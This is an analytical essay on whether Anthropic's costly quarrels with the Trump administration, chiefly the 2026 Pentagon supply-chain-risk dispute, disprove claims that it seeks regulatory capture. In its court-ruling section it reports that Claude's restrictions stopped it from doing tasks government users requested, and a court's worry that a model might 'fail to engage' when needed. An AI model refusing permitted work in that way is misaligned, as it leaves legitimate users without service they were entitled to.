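A company that wants favourable rules needs officials who will write them. In 2025 the same officials also awarded contracts and decided whose advice on AI counted, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reported that an AI company could lose both contracts and influence by falling out with the administration. Other companies were working hard to avoid that, and Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* described tech leaders "scrambling to cozy up" to Trump at White House events that Amodei did not attend.

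Anthropic did several things that a company seeking favour would avoid. Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) judged that his absence from the White House gave an opening to rivals such as OpenAI. He had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", according to Nolan. The company opposed the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws, backed SB 53 and criticised the administration's handling of chip exports.

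SB 53 shows why this counts as evidence. Anthropic could have stayed quiet about the bill, as OpenAI did until it had passed. Silence would have preserved some goodwill in Washington and risked only the bill. By supporting it publicly, Anthropic showed that it valued the law more than the goodwill. A company seeking short-term capture would have stayed quiet, because it wants things that the officials now in power can give.

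The argument is weaker against a company that wanted strict rules, because Washington wasn't offering any in 2025. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump officials pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science and technology office, complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in international efforts to govern AI. Courtesy would not have won a licensing regime from these officials. So a company whose plan depended on strict rules lost contracts and access by quarrelling with them, but it could still get those rules from the states.

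### Anthropic courted the administration too

The prediction also needs adjusting because Anthropic did seek the administration's favour, a week after Sacks's post. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) set out how much the company and the White House had in common. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million, and Anthropic was offering Claude across the federal government for $1. The company had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had talked with the President at an energy summit in Pennsylvania. In the statement, he quoted Vice President JD Vance twice and agreed with him both times.

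Gizmodo, in *Anthropic Wants to Get the White House Off Its Back*, interpreted the statement as a conciliatory gesture. Six weeks later Amodei went to Washington to meet Trump officials and a bipartisan group of senators. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, described the visit as an attempt to mend strained relations.

Both a sincere company with products to sell and a scheming one would do all this, so the courtship is weak evidence either way. The positions Amodei kept during it are more informative. In the October statement he defended Anthropic's opposition to the block on state laws that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike from Trump's budget bill. He stood by SB 53 for much the same reasons as Clark. He also said the real risk to American leadership in AI was the sale of US chips to Chinese data centres, not a state law that applied only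 to the largest companies.

Amodei made two economic arguments against the capture charge. The first was that SB 53 exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and its own revenue was running at $7 billion a year. This is a good answer to the claim that the law hurts startups, because a company trying to burden small rivals would not ask legislators to exempt them.

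His second argument was that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". This is true of the tens of thousands of startups that build on Claude, but not of the few that train competing models. A rule that hurt only those few would leave Anthropic with the same customers, who would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

### The same choices at rival companies

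If Anthropic's conduct was unusual, its rivals should have acted differently when they faced the same choices, and OpenAI did so on four occasions, two of them in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes how OpenAI negotiated with the government before a wide release of its model GPT-5.6. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) covers an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, that urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

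| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 2025 | Supported the bill publicly | Said it could "live with" the law after it passed |
| Pentagon contract, early 2026 | Kept its two red lines | Reached its own agreement |
| Government concern about new models, summer 2026 | Disputed how serious a security flaw was, and export controls took its newest models offline for nearly three weeks | Negotiated, and its chief executive Sam Altman called the process "very productive" |
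| Open-weight letter, July 2026 | Alone among frontier labs in not signing | Signed, as did Google |

The first two rows support the defenders. The third supports them much less, since any company might play down a flaw in its own product, and one that campaigns on safety has more reason than most to take such a warning seriously.

The open-weight letter could support the critics. Free models compete with the paid ones Anthropic sells, so a company that cared only about profit might refuse to sign. But Google and OpenAI sell paid models too, and they signed. Amodei said in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models, and he called the less capable ones "a public good". He also said that barring American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments. These statements are evidence against the cartel theory, which implies that Anthropic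 should want Chinese open models shut out of the American market.

The comparison with OpenAI has another weakness. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the White House by the time of the Pentagon dispute, so it gave up less by refusing than a company in good standing would have. The dispute also may not have been only about principle. Wiblin (2026) points out that the government accepted from OpenAI the same conditions for ending a contract that it had recently found intolerable from Anthropic. If Anthropic lost some of its business because officials disliked the company, that part of the loss is weak evidence of its scruples.

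### Hoffman, Wiblin and the limits of a character reference

Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" without mentioning what the company had given up. He was vouching for its character, and he is a partner in a firm that owns a stake in Anthropic and would gain if favourable rules made the company more valuable. Nolan also quotes the rest of his post, which praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI alongside Anthropic for trying to deploy AI safely. OpenAI had avoided Anthropic's quarrels and received the same praise, so his praise isn't evidence of what we can learn from those quarrels. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman personally, calling him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump.

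Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, gave a more detailed defence in a recording of 25 March 2026, about a month after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He is open about having spent years calling for more government oversight of advanced AI. He replied to three charges against Anthropic and its supporters, none of which was regulatory capture.

- **Hypocrisy.** The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin answered that it matters how a government intervenes. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes.
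- **Naivety.** Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, argued that no government would let a private company set terms for a technology as powerful as nuclear weapons. Wiblin replied that predicting retaliation doesn't justify it. He added that a government with that fear would have dealt with the whole industry and not with one company.
- **Contempt for democracy.** Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Wiblin granted that the Pentagon might reasonably take its business elsewhere. But he said a democracy also lets people refuse work they think is wrong.

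His answer on hypocrisy weakens one argument for Anthropic. If "more or less government control" is too crude a scale for judging people's views on AI, "friendly or hostile to the government" is too crude for judging a company's motives. Anthropic could sincerely object to autonomous weapons and still want licensing rules that suited it. Its refusal to drop the red lines is good evidence of its views on weapons and surveillance, but much weaker evidence of why it supports disclosure laws.

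The charge of naivety helps the defence, because a refusal reveals more about a company's motives when it could see the punishment coming, and Thompson thought this punishment was predictable. In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, a critical column published by RealClearMarkets in February 2026, before the designation, the public affairs professor Ivan Sascha Sheehan reported that the Pentagon was threatening to impose it. He warned that the losses could far exceed the value of the contract. Anthropic kept its red lines anyway. It might have thought the threat was a bluff, since Wiblin says the government had previously used the label only against foreign adversaries. But it still accepted a real risk of a heavy loss, which a company seeking regulatory capture would have had little reason to take.

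Wiblin also cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military use of their products as thought the military should use them however it wanted. He used the figure to answer Luckey, but it also suggests that the refusal was popular, and that popularity offsets part of the cost. One reader replied that many people in his circle, which overlaps with the effective altruism movement, were becoming "increasingly uncritical supporters" of Anthropic simply because it had stood up to an obviously bad actor.

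### Bootleggers and Baptists under one roof

Many of Anthropic's critics accept that its leaders mean what they say. Semafor's technology editor Reed Albergotti, who does not attack the company, wrote after the October 2025 quarrel that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) also quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried but still called its mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Sheehan allowed that Anthropic might be more earnest than its competitors, but he thought its altruism and its strategic interest aligned "a bit too neatly". The economist Bruce Yandle had explained four decades earlier how the two can align without anyone lying.

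In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled being surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in removing them. He compared them to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and profited from the Sunday closing laws that Baptists supported on principle. Regulators were content too, because a uniform closing day is easy to enforce.

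Yandle refined the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), arguing that lasting social regulation usually needs both groups. Baptists give politicians a moral reason to act, and bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics.

He also noticed that the two groups care about different parts of a law. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would want only a ban on legal sales. An observer can therefore look for commercial interest in the details of a rule without guessing what anyone believes. Yandle's favourite example was the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. Western mines lost the advantage of their low-sulphur coal, and high-sulphur interests in the east celebrated along with most environmental groups. Other clues he listed were stricter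 standards for new plants than for old ones, and exemptions for existing firms.

One of his cases shows how a company can bear a real cost from a rule and still profit from it, so looking only at the cost can mislead. In the early 1990s the US government restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser limited logging on 320,000 acres to comply. But the restrictions also closed more than five million acres of federal timberland, and the price of lumber soared. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81% more than a year earlier.

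In Yandle's original story, the Baptist and the bootlegger are different people. His later writing on the Kyoto climate agreement came closer to Anthropic's situation. It described bootleggers "in Baptist costumes", such as American corn growers who had defended an ethanol subsidy by pointing to global warming. But a costume implies pretence, and critics such as Shapira describe a company whose staff believe what they say and which benefits financially from acting on it. Yandle has since written about AI regulation himself, in an article that Reason lists as *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*.

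The theory works differently when one company plays both roles. The company supplies the moral argument and the political money, which in Anthropic's case included $20 million for a committee that supports AI restrictions. Outsiders also find it harder to see when the two interests diverge. Baptists can denounce a law that helps bootleggers without reducing drinking, but employees who think a bill has drifted towards the company's interests will usually argue about it in private. Anthropic does have Baptists outside the company, safety advocates who noticed such a drift in 2026 and attacked its draft bill as too weak.

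Refusing the Pentagon doesn't distinguish a company with both sincere and commercial motives from one with only sincere motives. If the first company's fear of autonomous weapons is sincere, it will refuse as often as the second. The likelihood ratio between the two is then 1, so a refusal doesn't favor either explanation over the other, however much it costs.

### What the rules do, whoever wanted them

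Sacks had reached a similar position by March 2026. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him saying that, whatever Anthropic's motive, its policy "plays into the hands of the big companies". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had already offered an explanation that had little to do with profit. Nolan reports that Krishnan complained in October 2025 of an "AI safety industrial complex" trying to use its influence in California to sneak in laws for the whole country, which a campaigner can do even while losing money. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller likewise set Amodei's motives aside and predicted that independent testing and complex compliance rules would shut out ten-person startups.

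Costly choices are poor evidence about whether the laws a company wants will protect incumbents at the public's expense. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law that a sincere company wants has a 40% chance of doing so, and a law that a schemer wants has a 60% chance. An observer who thinks either kind of company equally likely puts the chance of harm at 50%. If a costly refusal persuades the observer that the company is 80% likely to be sincere, that chance falls only to 44%, because sincere companies can write bad laws too. If motive shaped the drafting more strongly, so that a sincere company's law had only a 10% chance of harm, the same refusal would cut the overall chance from 35% to 20%. Nobody has measured how strongly motive shapes drafting, and Anthropic's losses can't be used to estimate it.

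Better evidence about effects would be which companies the rules cover, what compliance costs each of them, whether newcomers give up, and whether the rules prevent harm. In August 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's proposals on X in roughly these terms. He said the company had been ambivalent about an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and had objected to its lower threshold for exempting small companies. He also said it wanted CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to test the most capable models more rigorously than the rest, which would give challengers an advantage.

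These claims are specific enough to prove wrong, but they come from an interested party and describe what Anthropic asked for, which may differ from what the law will do. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because capability grows with the resources a developer can spend. If he is right, a fall in the number of AI developers would not by itself show that a rule had favoured the incumbents. A critic would have to show that the rule had made the market more concentrated than it would otherwise have been.

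Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, tried to identify such a rule in June. In April Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview, which it described as better than almost any human at exploiting software flaws, giving access only to selected partners and the government. The administration, which had scorned pre-release review of AI models, then adopted a voluntary version of it by executive order. Under the order, the National Security Agency decides through a classified process which models are covered. Companies that take part give the government 30 days of access before release and can earn "trusted partner" status.

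Alberto did not doubt Anthropic's honesty. He objected that the scheme would create two tiers of AI company, because business customers and investors would prefer a trusted one. He also compared the public quarrel between Anthropic and the government to professional wrestling, where the fights are staged. This comparison is hard to believe, because a staged fight doesn't require a blacklisting and a lawsuit, and later in June the administration imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

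His point about two tiers doesn't depend on the wrestling comparison. Anthropic gave the officials a powerful reason to act, and even while punishing Anthropic, the officials produced a scheme that could favour any large lab willing to cooperate. In August Amodei said he was very supportive of the administration's reported approach, though he wanted to see the details.

Even a tiered system would be capture only if it left the public worse off, and Kahn uses restaurants to suggest that it need not. San Francisco restaurants have to follow food safety and labour rules, which large chains probably find easier than family businesses do. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and Kahn thinks the public is clearly better off with the rules. The analogy is weaker for AI because training a leading model already costs billions of dollars. A small extra burden might matter little to anyone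 who could afford that, but losing one of five or six competitors would matter a great deal.

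## How much the break with the Trump administration cost

Anthropic's losses from the Pentagon dispute are better documented than its other losses. The company's executives gave sworn estimates of the damage, two federal courts examined the government's reasons, and Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing how little of its revenue came from government contracts. The sums in these documents differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

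### From the contract to the deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI into the department's work.

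Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always included the two prohibitions that became the red lines. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the prohibitions. They were already in place when the Pentagon granted the clearance and the contract.

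In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the red lines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so the Pentagon could no longer make an exception for Anthropic without breaking its own policy.

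From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

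Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and, according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

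### The President's order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have included business unrelated to defence.

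Agencies acted within days, and Lin's order lists the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission among those that cancelled, blocked or suspended Claude. The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close". Lin found the email difficult to reconcile with the memo, which Michael had written two days earlier.

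### Two statutes and two rulings

The government designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. National Law Review describes the result as a split because the company won under one law and lost under the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure against attacks on Pentagon systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
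| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage a system, extract its data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November | Lin's permanent injunction blocks it | In force |

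Lin had already suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and that Hegseth had no power under Section 3252 to make contractors boycott it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust the company, and Michael's memo had tied that distrust to Anthropic's statements in the press.

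The D.C. Circuit took a different view of the other law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a system without malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic could train its contractual limits into Claude, so a defence system that depended on Claude might "fail to engage" when the Pentagon needed it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk, she thought Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it did not cover an American company openly building safety restrictions into its products.

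The courts also weighed Claude's refusals and restrictions differently. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin described one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure how the model would perform. Lin appears to have described the same episode, but as a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

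Each ruling has well-connected critics. Joel Thayer of the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). On the other side, 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had announced its decision four days before making the formal finding. They include Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*), all of whom served in Democratic administrations.

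Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

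### A price for refusing or for speaking out

The majority's finding on free speech is the most relevant to what we can infer from the loss. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a serious penalty, but it found "no causal connection" between the two. On this account, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. In April, the same three judges had similarly attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, in an order quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

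If the majority is right, Anthropic lost the business only because it held to its red lines, and could have kept it by signing. The loss is then little evidence of why Anthropic wants laws on disclosure or testing, because the Pentagon did not penalize it for wanting them.

If Lin is right, Anthropic suffered its loss partly because it criticised the government in public. A firm concerned mainly with its image would have reason to refuse publicly, since a private refusal would win it no admiration. In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Lin's ruling, though a legal victory for Anthropic, therefore makes the loss slightly weaker evidence of sincerity than the D.C. Circuit's ruling does. Anthropic did not create all of the publicity, though. Lin noted that the Pentagon had also aired its side, and Amodei had complained to Michael about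 public statements by senior officials.

The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever a contract said, and she inferred that the company could not have escaped punishment simply by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. That would make the loss less of a choice. But Hegseth had told Anthropic the opposite three days earlier, so when it refused, it had every reason to believe that signing would end the threat.

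### OpenAI's agreement and Amodei's memo

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its business there. The best-known comparison of the terms comes from Amodei, who was not impartial. In a memo to employees on 27 February, which The Information later published, he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater" and much of their messaging "straight up lies".

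Some of the court record fits Amodei's suspicion that OpenAI accepted the clause Anthropic had refused. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But Amodei's contempt for OpenAI's safeguards doesn't show that his own were stronger. Anthropic's red lines were contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing on a deployed model, whereas OpenAI's "safety layer" suggests a technical control. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation out of worry that a model might "fail to engage", and that worry would seem to apply to OpenAI as well if its layer can block requests.

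OpenAI's agreement matters for the charge of capture because it showed that a company could keep the Pentagon's business and still advertise some safeguards. That option would have appealed to a firm that wanted both official favour and a reputation for caution. Anthropic refused even though it knew from Hegseth that rivals were willing to step in.

Amodei's memo gives a third explanation of the punishment. He told employees that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held its red lines "with integrity". If he was right, Anthropic was punished partly for its position on regulation, and the loss would bear much more directly on the capture charge. Neither court adopted this explanation, and a chief executive has an obvious motive to tell anxious staff that they are suffering for their principles.

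The memo shows that Amodei was thinking about OpenAI as a competitor within hours of the break, but not that rivalry caused the refusal, which he had settled on months before. He later apologised for the memo, though any supplier still hoping for a deal might have done the same.

The leak may have accidentally added to Anthropic's losses. It cannot have caused the designation, because the government's index dates the article to 4 March, one day after Hegseth's determination. But the emails between Amodei and Michael in the court record also end on 4 March, when Michael thought the two sides were close. If the leak helped end those talks, Anthropic lost a possible settlement for a reason that had little to do with its principles.

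### What the executives swore to

Anthropic's estimates of the damage come from declarations that three executives filed with its lawsuit in March. The Standard carried a Reuters summary of them.

| Executive | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna Rao, chief financial officer | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 2026 revenue at risk from Pentagon work alone |
| Rao | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Possible loss of 2026 revenue across the whole business |
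| Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of public sector | More than $150 million a year | Expected immediate loss from existing and expected Pentagon contracts |
| Ramasamy | More than $500 million a year | Expected public-sector revenue that could shrink or vanish if defence contractors cut ties |
| Paul Smith, chief commercial officer | More than $100 million | Expected sales that disappeared when a partner chose a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project |
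| Smith | About $180 million | Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions |
| Smith | $15 million | One paused contract |
| Smith | $5 million | Reduction in one fintech customer's $10 million contract |

These figures can't be added together because some are annual revenue, some are the value of deals under negotiation, and Ramasamy's two overlap. The changes to signed contracts were small compared with the forecasts. More than 100 business customers had also told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, but that doesn't mean they cancelled.

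Rao's estimate of billions accounted for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban as broadly as possible. It also assumed that the government's measures would stand, but Lin suspended them 17 days after Anthropic sued, so nobody can now say whether the forecast would have come true. To get an emergency order, Anthropic had to persuade a judge that serious harm was coming, so it had good reason to describe the worst plausible outcome, even under oath. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in April, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

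### What investors read

By the autumn Anthropic was telling investors in its prospectus that government agency contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint. At August's pace of about $65 billion a year, 1% would be about $650 million.

This figure doesn't measure the loss, though critics who think the loss was trivial can cite it. It covers contracts with government agencies, so it excludes the defence contractors and banks in the executives' declarations. Anthropic also reported it after the Pentagon and other agencies had stopped buying, so the share is small partly because those customers had left, and we can't use it to work out how much they would have spent.

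The figure also depends on how fast the rest of the company grew. The $500 million that Ramasamy expected from the public sector is less than 1% of August's revenue, but more than 5% of the pace of about $9 billion a year at the start of 2026. Ramasamy said that the annual pace of public-sector sales had quadrupled between December and January, and that Anthropic expected the business to reach several billion dollars over the next five years. Much of what Anthropic gave up was therefore future growth, which can't be established from the declarations or the prospectus.

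Anthropic's most likely loss for 2026 is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The Pentagon's own ban survived, so Anthropic has probably lost most of the revenue that Rao tied to Pentagon work. Lin's injunction removed the wider boycott that the multibillion-dollar forecast depended on. Anthropic still claims billions in lost business, but no court has assessed the sum, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian newspaper article that relays Al Jazeera and Reuters.

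Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that, beyond its effect on government sales, the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and could lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list remote dangers there because investors can sue over an omission, so the warning is weak evidence that the harm has happened.

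Later events tested one of Rao's predictions, that the government's actions could shake investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul describes as the most any company has raised by listing its shares. Anthropic might have raised more without the dispute, but investors did not abandon it.

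### The June export order

A separate federal action may have cost Anthropic as much as the Pentagon ban. In June the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions, and the models returned after nearly three weeks.

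At August's pace, Anthropic would earn about $3.75 billion in three weeks, though it presumably earned less in June. The loss must have been much smaller, because the two models earned only part of that revenue and some customers would have used older versions of Claude instead. If, to use invented numbers, the two models brought in a quarter of revenue and Anthropic lost half of that while they were offline, the loss would be about $470 million, which is comparable to the Pentagon business at stake.

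This loss is much weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than the Pentagon loss, because the company did not choose it. Nobody had threatened such an order when Amodei refused Hegseth's terms, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, according to Fortune (2026). Bad relations may have made officials quicker to act, but Anthropic's quarrel over the security flaw in its model is enough to explain the order. At most, the order shows the risk of being on poor terms with a government that can switch off a company's products.

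### What Anthropic could foresee

Anthropic twice decided to keep the red lines, and the second decision was much more expensive than the first. In autumn 2025 it risked an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years and its place on GenAI.mil. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. A company of Anthropic's size could have accepted the autumn risk for many reasons, including the hope that the Pentagon would back down.

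By 26 February it knew the penalty that Hegseth had threatened, which is close to what happened.

Anthropic also had reasons to expect to lose less than Hegseth threatened. He had threatened both to ban Claude and to force Anthropic to supply it, and he could not easily do both. Section 3252 gave him no authority over other agencies and did not let him make every defence contractor drop a supplier. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably have expected to defeat the broadest measures in court, as they did.

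Suppose that in February Anthropic saw a 60% chance that Hegseth would carry out his threat. Suppose also that if he did, Anthropic would certainly lose $500 million in government business, and there was a 25% chance that a wider boycott would survive in court and cost it another $3 billion. The expected loss would have been 0.6 × ($0.5 billion + 0.25 × $3 billion), or $750 million, about 8% of annual revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning at the start of the year. These numbers are only illustrative, but if they were right, a company seeking capture would have needed to expect at least $750 million in return, from its reputation or from later rules.

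Anthropic also tried to avoid the penalty, which suggests it did not want a fight. It had dropped most of its restrictions, and it was still exchanging contract drafts with Michael after Hegseth announced the designation. It also offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude. If the Pentagon had accepted that offer, Anthropic would have lost little beyond that customer. Anthropic therefore knowingly gave up the contract, but it risked the larger losses while hoping to avoid them.

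Anthropic's red lines may also have been less absolute than Amodei's public statement implied. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had described a way to make exceptions, in which the Pentagon would call the company in real time for permission. He used this to support his claim that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military decisions. If his account is right, Anthropic was willing to consider exceptions but wanted to decide on them itself. A firm worried about unreliable weapons might want that, though a military customer would understandably refuse.

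### How long the loss has lasted

Relations with the White House improved fairly quickly. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's order, Amodei discussed the Mythos model with senior White House officials, in talks that Lin's order describes as "productive and constructive". News reports at the time said that the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model. In late September Amodei had dinner with Trump. Around the same time Anthropic and five other companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on AI, which the Associated Press described as the companies' promise to police themselves. Because Anthropic's rivals signed it too, the accord is evidence only that the administration was no longer shunning Anthropic.

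A critic can reasonably say that the quarrel did Anthropic little harm, since it ended in dinner with the President within seven months, but the reconciliation didn't include the Pentagon. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's Nasdaq debut, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two red lines in Lin's account of the negotiations. He also confirmed that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", though it had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

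Freedom Bunker linked Michael's interview to a fall in Anthropic's new shares. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, closed at $97.17, and were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened the next morning. About 60% of that fall happened on the first day, before he spoke.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling also means that the break still burdens companies that do business with Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns contractors that they may have to find and report any use of Claude in federal work, and stop using it if the Pentagon tells them to. This gives contractors a reason to choose a similar model over Claude.

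In CSET's terms, the continuing exclusion looks like an installment cost, which Anthropic bears for as long as it keeps the red lines. That would make it better evidence of conviction than a single refusal in February, since the company has had nine months to reconsider. But this holds only if Anthropic could end the exclusion by dropping the red lines. The government has told Lin that it could not trust the company whatever a contract said, and Michael's complaints in November went beyond the red lines. If the Pentagon would now refuse Claude on any terms, Anthropic is no longer choosing to bear the cost, and the months since March add little evidence of conviction beyond the original refusal.

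Winning the remaining case might not bring the business back either. When Lin suspended the government's measures in March, she said the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

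## Customers refused and models held back

Hegseth decided how heavily to punish Anthropic for keeping the red lines. The company has also accepted losses that nobody imposed on it, by turning away customers and keeping models off the market. It chose how large those losses would be and could usually end them when it liked, so critics can more easily argue that it picked small ones.

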